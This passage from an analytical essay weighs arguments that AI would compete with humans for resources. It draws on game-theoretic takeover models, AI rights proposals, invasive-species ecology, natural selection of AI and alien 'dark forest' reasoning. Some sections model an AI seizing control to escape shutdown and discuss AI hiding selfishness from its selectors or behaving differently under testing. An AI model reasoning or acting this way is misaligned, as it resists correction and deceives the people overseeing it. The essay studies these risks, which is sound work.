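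Goldstein also worries about how far a war would spread once it began. In one of his examples, each side gets 0.4 if both limit their attacks and 0.1 if both wage total war. A side that wages total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Human enemies have often settled on limits that both could recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. But an AI may have no civilians or cities for people to spare in return for it sparing theirs, and its data centres may be in the middle of human cities.

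He proposes remedies based on these causes. People could measure AI capabilities better, limit how fast they grow, and design AI to analyse information more as people do. They could give AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides had a border to respect. They could also give AI property to trade with, or bring it into democratic politics, since democracies rarely fight each other.

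Some of these remedies work against others. Goldstein wants AI systems to resemble people, but he also suggests giving them very different designs from one another so that they have trouble uniting. A limit on growth would be one of the bargains he expects to be difficult, and it would be much easier to impose before any AI was strong enough to object.

### A model without deals

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Denis Saklakov (2026) asks when an AI would do better by taking control than by obeying. The AI earns one unit of reward per time step, and at each step people shut it down permanently with probability *p*. At any time it can give up a one-off amount of reward, *C*, to take control, after which nobody can shut it down. Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds and that bargaining is impossible.

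If γ again measures the AI's patience, obeying forever is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)) and taking control is worth γ/(1 − γ) − *C*. So the AI does better by taking control when

*C* < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

For a patient AI with γ at 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the right-hand side is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so it would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove that risk. With γ at 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would give up fewer than four. With γ at 0.5, it wouldn't take control even if the risk of shutdown were 50% and it had to give up no reward.

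Saklakov then considers how people would respond. If the AI would lose nothing by taking control, people who know this will try to shut it down first, so there is no stable peace. If the AI would lose by taking control, both sides can be content to leave each other alone.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *q*, and that people shut the AI down if it fails. The patient AI then compares 99*q* − *C* with 50.25. Even if the attempt itself involves no loss (*C* = 0), it is worthwhile only if *q* is above about 51%. If *C* = 10, *q* must be above about 61%.

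We also can't learn much about competition for resources from the model, because the AI earns the same one unit per step after taking control as before. It fights only to avoid being switched off. If people never switched it off, obeying would be worth 100 and taking control at most 99. So the two sides could explore a deal in which people make shutdown less likely and the AI gives them some assurance in return. But they might not be able to trust each other to keep the deal, which is Fearon's commitment problem again.

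### Peace on worse terms

A deal can prevent a war and still leave people worse off than they were before AI existed. Aydin Mohseni examines this possibility in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026). In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Many people hope that humans and AI will have one because each will need the other.

In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people gives them a share only because it needs what they provide, such as labour and infrastructure. If it could produce 60% as much without them, their contribution is worth 40% of its output, so it will give up at most 40% of the resources. It will give up less as it becomes more independent.

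People may need a smaller share of resources than they did before AI, because AI can make resources more productive in human hands. In the function Mohseni uses for calculations, if each unit of resources becomes four times as productive for people, they need only a quarter of the total to be as well off as before. Trade can give them that quarter only while the AI alone could produce less than 75% of what it and people produce together. Even then, an AI with a lot of bargaining power might give them much less, because it only has to give them enough to keep them working, or to match what they would have if bargaining failed. Once it needs nothing from people, it loses something by leaving them any resources.

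People would have one other source of leverage in the damage they could do if bargaining failed. An AI that no longer needed people would have reason to bargain only if it would lose more from this damage than from giving them the share they require. The damage matters relative to what the AI can produce, so if the AI became ten times as productive and people could destroy only as much as before, their threat would matter a tenth as much.

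Dependence doesn't protect everyone equally, either. Mohseni finds that if several similar groups can supply what the AI needs, they will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Similarly, Pizarro needed Andean allies, but he didn't need any particular people, so none of them could set the terms of Spanish rule.

History also has examples of what can happen when the stronger side has no use for the weaker one. British settlers in Tasmania mainly wanted grazing land, whereas the Spaniards in Peru had wanted workers for their mines and estates. Within about thirty years of the settlers' arrival in 1803, violence and disease had reduced Tasmania's Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred. Mohseni's own example is US horses and mules, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

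When people have no leverage left, their welfare depends on how much the AI cares about it. Mohseni represents this as a weight between 0 and 1, where an AI with a weight of 1 cares about nothing else. If people need a share *x* of the resources, the AI produces κ per unit of resources towards its own goal, and people's welfare before AI was *b*, the weight must be at least

κ*x*/(κ*x* + *b*).

With *x* at 0.25 and *b* at 0.63, as in the example above, the weight must be at least 0.8 when κ is 10 and about 0.98 when κ is 100. The exact numbers depend on the units, but a more capable AI gives up more by sparing people, so it has to care about them more to do so.

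That pattern depends on the AI having an insatiable goal, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable for the goal as the AI's capability grows. The pattern also weakens if people's needs shrink fast enough. If resources became more productive for people as quickly as for the AI, κ*x* and the required weight would both stay the same.

Competition between AI systems could make matters worse. Suppose a caring AI leaves people 20% of its resources and an uncaring one leaves them nothing. If monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and confiscate 30% of what each has, uncaring systems lose 15% on average. They still keep 85% of their resources, compared with 80% for caring systems. If systems with more resources spread faster, the uncaring ones will gradually replace the caring ones.

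Mohseni proves these results within the model but only assumes that AI will become independent of people and that people's threats will become less effective. If new jobs that only people can do keep appearing, trade could continue to protect them. The conclusion that people would end up worse off also requires the AI to want their resources, because an AI that didn't want them could leave them alone even without a deal or any affection for people.

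### Could trade and law keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib make the most developed proposal for relying on trade and law. They argue that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations already can. An AI with no rights can't rely on people's promises, so it has little reason to cooperate. If it could enforce a contract, both sides could start with small exchanges and continue as long as both profited. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more to both sides than war in the long run.

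Barnett (2024) makes a similar case in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, arguing that an AI has less reason to deceive people or escape their control if the law lets it pursue its own goals openly. Barnett and two colleagues also made the comparison between AI and ordinary technologies like cars.

These arguments explain Monaco quite well. A French investor can buy a flat there, so France would gain little and lose a great deal by conquering it. They explain the colonial record less well. Fazal notes that African and Asian states which had signed commercial deals with imperial powers were more likely to disappear than Latin American and Middle Eastern states, where the same powers had consulates and embassies. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh and Punjab but never sent them diplomatic missions, and it later annexed both. Trade didn't protect a state that the stronger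 side had not recognised as an equal. Recognition may have helped, as Salib and Goldstein would hope, though imperial powers may have recognised the states that were harder to conquer anyway.

Another difficulty with the law is that someone has to enforce it. Mohseni points out that if people can't, the enforcer must be another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself. Enforcement then depends on whether the other AI cares about people or the constraint holds. Defenders of trade can reply that AI will make the world so rich that an AI could leave people enough to live on while giving up almost nothing. Mohseni answers that an AI has no reason to give up even a little if doing so gets it nothing it wants. Yudkowsky takes the same view of whether an AI would leave the Earth its sunlight.

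The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different AI systems. Salib and Goldstein leave out the most capable ones, which, in words that Mohseni quotes, "may simply not need anything from humans". Which side is right depends on whether people will keep enough leverage, either because AI needs them or because they can hurt it. If they do, trade and law could keep the peace between people and AI systems with quite different goals, and the advantage step would be false. Otherwise, the step is probably true of any AI that wants what people have.

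People can offer AI the most, and threaten it the most, while it still depends on them. Mohseni therefore recommends binding AI to future terms during that period and tracking how much it still needs people, as well as how capable it is.

Leverage only partly explains why France doesn't seize Monaco. Even if France lost all interest in trading with Monaco and no other country would object to an invasion, most French people would still think it outrageous to invade. An AI with nothing to gain or fear from people would need a similar moral objection to taking their resources, and no treaty or contract could give it one.

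## What do invasive species show about competition for resources?

Weeds have no moral objections of the kind that help to protect Monaco. Every species uses light, water or food to reproduce, without scruples about crowding out its neighbours, so a critic can build a parody around any species that people carry to a new place. More food and space would help it multiply, and it takes what it can reach. The native species need some of the same resources. The newcomer can't negotiate for a share, so it does best by taking, and nothing in its makeup holds it back when the natives decline. These five steps imply that every newcomer should ruin the native species, but most don't.

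The parody about weeds is harder to dismiss than the one about corporations, because weeds have no human members to restrain them. If most weeds are still harmless, something other than human scruples must be limiting them.

### How many newcomers do harm

Biologists call a species alien if people have moved it outside its natural range, and invasive if it then spreads and does damage. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) count more than 37,000 established alien species worldwide in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, which they wrote for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature. Studies have found harm from more than 3,500 of these species, nearly one in ten. The share ranges from 6% of the plants to 22% of the invertebrates. The true numbers are probably higher, because a species counts as invasive only if somebody has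 documented its effects.

Many introduced species never establish themselves. According to the "tens rule", which ecologists drew from British records, about one in ten does, and one in ten of those becomes a pest, which would mean that only 1% of introductions produce a pest. But Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, found that about 50% of introduced vertebrates established themselves and about 50% of those spread, or about a quarter of those introduced. *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* reports that Jeschke and another colleague later proposed replacing the 10% figure with 25% for plants and invertebrates.

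The answer also depends on how long ago the species arrived. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, studied 7,866 ornamental plant species grown in Hawaii between 1840 and 1999. Overall, 5.3% had started to reproduce in the wild, and the state listed 0.5% as noxious. But of the 815 species that arrived more than 80 years ago, 31% had gone wild and 3% were noxious. Of the more recent arrivals, 2.4% had gone wild. The older plants may differ in other ways, but a plant also needs time to escape from gardens and build up its numbers. In Australia, 2,739 of 26,242 alien plants are invasive so far, and *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* cites a prediction that another 5,907 will become weeds, which would raise the share from 10% to 33%.

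So the critic is right that most newcomers do little harm. But a short record makes them look safer than they are, and capable AI systems have a very short record.

A low rate of harm is also less reassuring when there are many arrivals. If each of 100 arrivals independently has a 1% chance of doing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The parody is therefore good evidence against the claim that almost anything that seeks resources without scruples causes a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence against the claim that at least one such thing eventually will.

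The worst invasive species drive others to extinction. Roy and colleagues report that invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, and were the only cause of 16%. They also attribute 1,215 local extinctions to at least 218 invasive species, about 0.6% of established alien species.

### What makes a newcomer dangerous

The sea walnut, a jellyfish-like animal from the Americas, depleted the plankton that anchovies eat in the Black Sea and helped cause the anchovy population to collapse. It has also spread to the Mediterranean, the Baltic and the North Sea, but Roy and colleagues say the same hasn't happened there. The sea walnut needs food just as much in all four seas, so that need can't explain the difference.

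One common explanation for such differences, known as enemy release, is that a newcomer does well when it has left its predators, parasites and diseases behind. *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the evidence for six leading hypotheses and found more support for enemy release than for the tens rule. The sea walnut had no effective predator in the Black Sea until 1997, when a relative that eats it arrived. Sea walnut numbers then fell sharply.

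Enemy release resembles the factor that seems to matter most for corporations and states, which behave worst where nobody nearby is strong enough to stop them. An advanced AI would also be new to its surroundings, and its only enemies would be people who opposed it and whatever they built to oppose it.

Introduced species are also more likely to establish themselves when many individuals are released. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* discusses insects and other organisms that people release to attack weeds. About 61% of these establish themselves, compared with the 10% of the tens rule, partly because people release so many of them on purpose. AI systems resemble these insects more than they resemble a stray seed in a shipment of grain, since companies design them to be useful in the human economy and run huge numbers of copies. The 10% figure is therefore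 a poor guide to AI.

About 90% of the global extinctions in which invasive species were a major cause happened on islands. Many island species live nowhere else, so a species can go extinct when an invader reaches a single island. The brown tree snake, for example, wiped out the Guam flycatcher, a bird that lived only on Guam. People live on every continent, which would protect them against a local competitor but not against one that had spread as widely as they have.

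The snake was a predator, whereas the resource competition argument is about competitors. Competition accounts for 24% of the documented ways in which invasive species harm native ones, and predation for 18%. But a predator can more easily wipe out a species. The snake could live on lizards when birds became scarce, so it kept eating the last few birds. A competitor often leaves native species some food or some habitat where they do better. This suggests that losing a competition for resources would more often shrink a population than wipe it out, though a large enough decline would still be a catastrophe.

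The most common kind of harm, at 27%, is change to the ecosystem itself, such as its soil or water. North American beavers cause this by building dams. A newcomer can therefore ruin the natives' habitat without needing any of the resources they live on, so harm doesn't always depend on the rivalry step.

People have also removed many invaders, such as rats and goats. Over the past century, 88% of eradication attempts on 998 islands succeeded, though most attempts at sea failed. But the native species relied on help from a much more capable species, and people facing an advanced AI couldn't count on similar help.

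### A model of competition

Ecologists often describe competition with a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who studied populations mathematically in the 1920s. If there are *N*₁ residents and *N*₂ newcomers, then

growth of the resident population = *r*₁*N*₁(1 − (*N*₁ + *aN*₂)/*K*₁)

growth of the newcomer population = *r*₂*N*₂(1 − (*N*₂ + *bN*₁)/*K*₂).

The carrying capacities *K*₁ and *K*₂ are how many of each species the habitat could support without the other. The competition coefficient *a* measures how much one newcomer holds back the residents, compared with one extra resident, and *b* measures the reverse effect. Each *r* is the rate at which a species grows when it has plenty of room.

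Suppose both carrying capacities are 100 and both coefficients are 0.5. The populations stop changing when *N*₁ + 0.5*N*₂ = 100 and *N*₂ + 0.5*N*₁ = 100, which gives about 67 of each. The resident species loses a third of its population but survives.

Now suppose *a* is 1.2 and *b* is still 0.5. A full population of 100 newcomers holds the residents back as much as 120 extra residents would, which is more than the habitat can support, so any remaining residents dwindle. The residents can't keep the newcomers out, because 100 residents hold the newcomers back only as much as 50 extra newcomers would. The newcomer population ends at 100 and the resident population at zero.

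With *a* at 0.9, the resident would survive, but with a population of only 18. The growth rates affect how quickly the populations change, but not which species survives.

A newcomer can also displace the resident by making better use of the habitat. If both coefficients stay at 0.5 but the newcomer's carrying capacity rises from 100 to 250, its full population has the same effect on the resident as 125 more residents would, and the resident again disappears. In general, the newcomer eliminates the resident if *aK*₂ is greater than *K*₁ and *bK*₁ is less than *K*₂. An AI with better technology might have a higher carrying capacity because it could support more activity with the same land and energy.

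In every version of this example, the two species are rivals that seek resources without scruples, but whether they coexist depends on the numbers. The parody therefore refutes any argument that infers disaster from unscrupulous rivalry alone. It can't show that AI is safe, because nobody knows the corresponding numbers for AI and people.

The model also leaves out planning and bargaining, which species can't do. Some species benefit each other, as bees and flowers do, but through evolution rather than agreement. An AI could make a deal with people that left both better off, which might make it safer than an invasive species. But it could also wait to seize resources until people were too weak to stop it, which might make it more dangerous. Because species can't choose between trade and seizure, they are weak evidence for or against the advantage step.

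But invasive species do show that one species can displace others without malice or intelligence. Zebra mussels, which have no brain, have smothered native mussels in many North American lakes. So the objection that a machine couldn't hate us doesn't answer the resource competition argument.

### Elephants and gnats

A different argument from biology centers on intelligence. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets out three steps: humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities, humans would lose control of the future if another "species" had better abilities, and AI will be that species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because the survival of gorillas now depends on what people decide. Carlsmith likes the argument as a short explanation of why people worry, but says it is "very far from airtight logic".

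Grace replies that elephants are much more intelligent than gnats and have in no sense beaten them. Elephants don't rule gnats, and they don't obviously have more control over their surroundings. This refutes the unqualified claim that the more intelligent species ends up in charge. It is weaker evidence about species that compete, because elephants and gnats compete for few resources and their competition coefficients would be close to zero.

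Grace also doubts that human dominance comes from individual intelligence. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. The American's power comes from knowledge shared and stored over many generations, and from living among people who are good at coordinating. Without those advantages, an AI that was only as clever as one person might achieve no more than the Stone Age genius.

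But AI has some of those advantages. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating, which could leave them in an even stronger position than the simple argument from intelligence suggests. Elephants can't absorb that knowledge, which is a relevant difference between them and AI. Grace adds that Bob's power also depends on what society lets him do, such as own property and get paid. If an AI's earnings go to its owners, it may gain little power by working.

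The second species argument is still based on a single case, since only one species has ever dominated the others in this way. It also doesn't explain why an AI would want to dominate humans. Gorillas lost their forests because people wanted timber and farmland, not because people were clever. In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that comparisons with gorillas implicitly assume that AI would have the drives evolution gave humans. An intelligent system might have no overarching goals. Two replies to this are instrumental convergence and natural selection.

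### Would natural selection make AI selfish?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI will evolve, and that evolution usually produces selfishness. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent propagate at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. No lion is trying to spread its genes, but a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear.

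According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others, so it can happen without DNA. AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and customers adopt some more than others.

Hendrycks imagines companies giving their AI agents constraints such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company might instead tell its agents not to get caught breaking the law. These agents would have more options, so they would tend to make more money, and other companies would copy the approach. If this is right, the no-restraint step doesn't depend on a mistake in training, because competition would replace scrupulous AI with less scrupulous AI, much as uncaring systems replace caring ones in Mohseni's model.

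Suppose 1% of AI systems are willing to break the law, and their numbers grow 5% faster per generation than the others'. The ratio of lawbreakers to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.05 each generation, so they are a majority after 95 generations. Now suppose developers inspect each generation and discard 10% of the lawbreakers. The ratio is then multiplied by 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945, and the lawbreakers gradually die out, although Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases.

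Boudry and Friederich's main reply to Hendrycks, in *The Selfish Machine?*, is that AI development looks more like domestication than like evolution in the wild. Breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive animals from reproducing. Dog breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions just as evolution in the wild does, so meeting them doesn't show whether selfishness will spread. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts with this broad meaning of natural selection and then draws conclusions that follow only for selection without a breeder. GPT-5 followed GPT-4 because people decided what to build, test and release, not because GPT-4 competed and reproduced in the wild.

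The reply refutes the claim that selection alone will make AI selfish. But Boudry and Friederich themselves stress that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since some people breed dogs to fight and armies may want lethal AI.

Breeders also need a reason to select against harmful behaviour. Boudry and Friederich point out that competition made flying safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash. But those passengers are protecting their own lives. If a company's AI gets away with breaking the law, the company may profit while the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. Its customers then have much less reason to select against the behaviour.

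An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what Hendrycks was trying to explain. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it wouldn't work against Bostrom or Omohundro. In their view, an AI that cared only about bolts could have a reason to deceive people to get more bolts, even if it hadn't evolved to be selfish. This is an example of instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave aside. Even a domesticated goat will eat the neighbour's vegetables if there is no fence, because farmers bred goats for milk, not to stay out of other people's gardens.

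In the essay for Human Progress, Boudry does discuss instrumental convergence, noting that no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate. But a program that models only the board couldn't resist, whatever its goal. Boudry's better suggestion is to give AI only conditional goals, which apply while it is running and remain subject to further instructions. An AI with such goals would lack one reason to compete with people, so the suggestion is relevant to the no-restraint step. Whether developers can reliably give AI such goals is a separate question.

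### If AI went feral

Domesticated animals go feral when people no longer control their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power or money could be a grave danger. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without them. In Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, some programs evolved into parasites that live off others.

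The two sides disagree about how close AI is to going feral. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses Müller and colleagues' main objection to the comparison with domestication. They argue that farmers select cows for milk, which doesn't make cows harder to control, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people control animals largely because people have more of that ability. Boudry replies that chess computers have improved for decades without becoming unruly. This reply isn't very strong, because being good at chess doesn't help a program evade its owner, whereas being good at planning and understanding people might.

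Müller and colleagues also point out that anyone can copy and modify an AI whose developers have published its parameters. Boudry answers that dogs and crops had thousands of independent breeders too. That is still domestication, but having thousands of breeders makes it harder to ensure that nobody breeds something dangerous or lets it escape. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable thresholds for when an AI system can evolve enough to need controls. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a serious threat does not justify postponing cost-effective protection.

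Boudry doubts that AI would end the world even if some of it went feral. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. But this is mostly true of species that have lived together for a long time, since we can no longer observe the pairs in which one destroyed the other. Newly arrived species are a better comparison for AI, and a new predator wiped out the Guam flycatcher. Boudry mentions one exception, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction, but thinks feral AI would differ because it would have to compete with domesticated AI working for people.

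This would be like introducing a predator to control a pest, which people have often done. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* finds that only about 0.8% of the organisms released against weeds seriously damaged the populations of other plants. This good record for deliberate introductions owes a lot to the tests that biologists run before releasing anything. But an advanced AI, unlike an insect, might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

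## Would the same reasoning make us fear alien civilizations?

In 2023, an opponent of AI fears wrote a satirical post called "You can't prove aliens aren't on their way to destroy the Earth". The author complained that sceptics have to answer one plausible-sounding point after another, all of which presuppose fictional things. In the post, a believer in AI catastrophe, the Doomer, argues with a sceptic, the Muggle. The Muggle replies "Now you're getting it" when the Doomer objects that something sounds like Pascal's mugging, a demand to act on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

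One critic answered that people can sensibly study a danger before the dangerous thing exists. Before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether one might ignite the atmosphere. This is a good reply to the objection that the danger is fictional, but the physicists had equations that could settle their question, and nobody has such equations for AI or aliens.

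The post also raises the question of why aliens with unlimited resources would want ours. The critic replied that an advanced AI might find nearly unlimited energy but wouldn't have unlimited atoms or space on Earth. If someone had told it to maximise iPhone production, it wouldn't stop when everyone had two.

Others have made the comparison in earnest. After AI leaders and researchers signed a statement that ranked the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, Omaar (2023), in *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse*, called preparing for it as preposterous as preparing for an alien invasion. Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, objects more specifically to the overconfidence of people who treat catastrophe as obvious once you accept a few maxims. One such maxim, "intelligent beings seek control over resources", covers aliens as well as AI. Hanania still thinks a 4% chance that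 AI wipes us out, in a way we could do something about, is high enough for people to work on.

The five steps seem to fit an advanced alien civilization at least as well as they fit AI. Matter and energy would help it achieve nearly any goal, so it would seek them, and people hold some. A civilization that could cross interstellar space would probably be strong enough to take what it wanted. Nobody has trained it to care about us. By this reasoning, advanced aliens would ruin humanity if they could reach us. Whether that conclusion is absurd depends partly on how aliens would behave, which novelists, economists and game theorists have worked out in some detail.

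### The dark forest

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) is the best-known expression of the fear of aliens. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Culture becomes a dark forest* quotes the passage that explains the novel's title: "Every civilization is an armed hunter stalking through the trees like a ghost."

The argument in the novel starts from two axioms. Survival is the primary need of every civilization, and civilizations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays the same. Liu adds the chain of suspicion, in which neither of two civilizations can tell whether the other is friendly or what the other suspects, so even two friendly civilizations have reason to fear each other. He also adds the technological explosion, in which a civilization might advance enormously in the time it takes a message to cross between stars, so a weak neighbour could soon be a strong one. The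 safest policy is then to keep silent and to destroy any civilization you find.

Civilizations in hiding would solve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe seems to have plenty of room for life but we have found no sign of any. An older solution, the berserker hypothesis, is that self-reproducing machines hunt down living things wherever they appear. The name comes from stories Fred Saberhagen wrote in the 1960s. Such machines ought to be easier to notice than hidden civilizations.

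In 2026, the blogger changkun used computer-checked proofs in *Dark Forest Theory* to show that Liu's axioms don't lead to his conclusion by themselves. Two civilizations could both put survival first in a finite universe and still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if a greater power enforced their treaties, if attacks nearly always failed, or if they lived close enough to deal with each other often. Liu's argument therefore needs extra assumptions to rule out all four possibilities.

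### When striking first pays

Suppose that two civilizations have found each other, and that each must choose between striking first and waiting. In changkun's model, a strike succeeds with probability *q*. If it fails, it gives away the attacker's position, and the victim's return strike also succeeds with probability *q*. Extinction is a loss of *M*, a strike costs *K*, and the other side strikes with probability *r*. On average,

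waiting is worth −*rqM*, and striking first is worth −(1 − *q*)*qM* − *K*.

So striking first is better when

*r* > 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*).

With *M* at 1,000, *K* at 10 and *q* at 0.7, the threshold is about 31%. A civilization that puts the chance of an attack at 50% expects to lose 350 by waiting and 220 by striking, so it strikes. At 20%, it expects to lose 140 by waiting and still 220 by striking, so it waits. If strikes succeed only 20% of the time, the threshold rises to 85%. Increasing *M*, the loss from extinction, hardly lowers the threshold because a civilization risks extinction whether it strikes or waits, and the threshold never falls below 1 − *q*.

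The chain of suspicion is supposed to push *r* up until everyone strikes. If 10% of civilizations would attack no matter what, some friendly ones might attack out of fear of them, which raises the threat and frightens more friendly ones. If the share of friendly civilizations that attack always equals the latest estimate of the threat, the estimate rises from 10% to 19%, then to 27%, and eventually approaches 100%.

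But that assumes some friendly civilizations would attack at nearly any level of fear. If they all follow the rule above and *q* is 0.7, a 10% threat is well below the threshold, so none of them attacks and the chain never starts. If 40% of civilizations were hostile from the start, all the friendly ones would attack at once.

With a 10% threat, then, friendly civilizations can keep the peace as long as each expects the others to. But if each expects the others to attack, attacking is the best reply, so they can also end up at war. Peace is better for both sides, but war may be the safer bet. If a civilization has no idea whether friendly ones will attack and assumes a 50% chance, the total chance of an attack is 10% plus half of 90%, or 55%, which is above the threshold. In general, when *K* is tiny compared with *M*, striking is the safer bet if *q* is more than half the share of civilizations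 that aren't hostile, here 45%. changkun proves that civilizations will choose the safer bet if each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of *q*.

Keeping silent takes much less to justify. It is better than broadcasting when

(increase in the chance of detection) × (increase in the risk of extinction after detection) × *M*

is greater than the benefits of contact plus the cost of hiding. If broadcasting makes detection just one percentage point more likely, and detection adds seven points to the risk of extinction, the product is 0.0007*M*. For a civilization that values its survival at a million units, contact would have to be worth about 700 to make up for that. This part of the argument does depend on *M* being enormous. A civilization willing to run small risks for knowledge or company might broadcast anyway.

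These formulas don't include competition for resources. As changkun notes, the model never uses the axiom about finite matter. Liu's hunters could kill other civilizations for fear of what those civilizations might become, even if they wanted nothing that their victims own. In Bostrom's terms, the hunters act on self-preservation rather than resource acquisition, so the dark forest parodies a slightly different argument about AI.

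### Hunters in a simulation

changkun also simulated two small universes. In one, a hundred civilizations inherit their habits from earlier survivors. With 10% of them hostile and *q* at 0.7, broadcasting fell from 70% of civilizations to 5% or less in all twelve runs, as the formula predicts. Striking first also died out among the friendly ones, although it was supposed to be the safer bet. The reason is that two civilizations rarely found each other at the same time. Most strikes hit someone who hadn't noticed the attacker, while failed strikes and witnesses made attacking dangerous.

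In the other universe, civilizations grow, occasionally make sudden leaps in ability, and use the formulas to decide what to do. The friendly ones struck 68% of the civilizations they found that were at most a fifth their size, 1% of their equals, and none that were larger. Removing all the hostile civilizations made almost no difference. Removing the sudden leaps halved the overall strike rate, from 36% to 18% of the civilizations they found, and raising the penalty for striking a hundredfold cut it to 1%.

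The settings are invented, so these percentages aren't estimates of anything real. But the pattern is familiar from corporations and states, where rough equals restrained each other and the weak often fared badly. Kuusela and Roy (2024) likewise found that a strong civilization may attack a weaker one if it expects to be overtaken and is unsure of the other's intentions. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) summarises their model. Fearon's commitment problem works the same way between states.

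### Fear of retaliation

In the early Cold War, some American planners argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had enough nuclear weapons to be a serious threat. They reasoned that war was inevitable and would be worse later. The United States never attacked, in large part because it feared retaliation, and Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, thinks the same fear would restrain aliens.

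To get away with an attack, a civilization must identify all the targets that matter, hit them, permanently destroy the victim's ability to hit back, and have no other civilization respond. Korhonen multiplies the four probabilities together:

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no one else responds).

If the attacker is 95% sure of each of the four, its chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If it is 90% sure of each, the chance is about 34%. To bring the chance below 1%, it would have to be about 99.75% sure of each.

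An attacker would struggle to be sure of anything so far away. Even if the galaxy held a million civilizations, they would be about 200 light years apart on average. The attacker's information would be 200 years old, and an attack at nearly the speed of light would take another 200 years. With 100,000 civilizations, the total delay would be almost 900 years, long enough for the victim to settle other planets or build weapons of its own. Korhonen compares the attacker to a sixteenth-century invader who sees sailing boats off a modern beach resort and decides that his war galleon has nothing to fear. Signals that seem primitive could even be bait, set out by an advanced civilization to draw out aggressors and destroy them.

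Survivors are another problem, because a population of five thousand growing by 1% a year would reach seven billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen gives a little more than 700 years, but that would take 2% growth.) A spacecraft fast enough to reach another star is also a powerful weapon. At half the speed of light, two tonnes of spacecraft would carry as much energy as all the world's nuclear weapons, based on Korhonen's estimate of the stockpile.

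To estimate how much punishment would deter an attacker, Korhonen takes a rough figure from nuclear strategy, where some analysts think the threat of losing ten cities is enough. The ten largest American cities hold about 8% of the country's population, so an 18.5% chance of losing everything is a larger expected loss.

But a civilization should also consider the risk of not attacking. One that puts its chance of being wiped out by a neighbour at 50% might well prefer an 18.5% chance of punishment. Deterrence works only if attacking is more dangerous than waiting, so Korhonen's probabilities can't show whether it would work without an estimate of how likely the neighbour is to attack.

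Korhonen also argues that a civilization too powerful to fear anybody would gain no security by destroying us and wouldn't need our planet. A people able to live on starships for centuries must be very good at recycling, and would find plenty of material in asteroids and uninhabited planets without fighting for it. This is a good objection to the advantage step for aliens with all of space to choose from, but it fails for a civilization that wants every star system it can reach. Korhonen doubts that our galaxy contains any such civilizations, since we would expect to see the damage.

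Korhonen and changkun disagree about whether people should send messages into space. Korhonen considers it fairly low-risk, because paranoid aliens would have to worry that the message was bait. In changkun's model, any increase in the risk of detection is a reason for silence if survival matters enough.

### Neighbours nobody has seen

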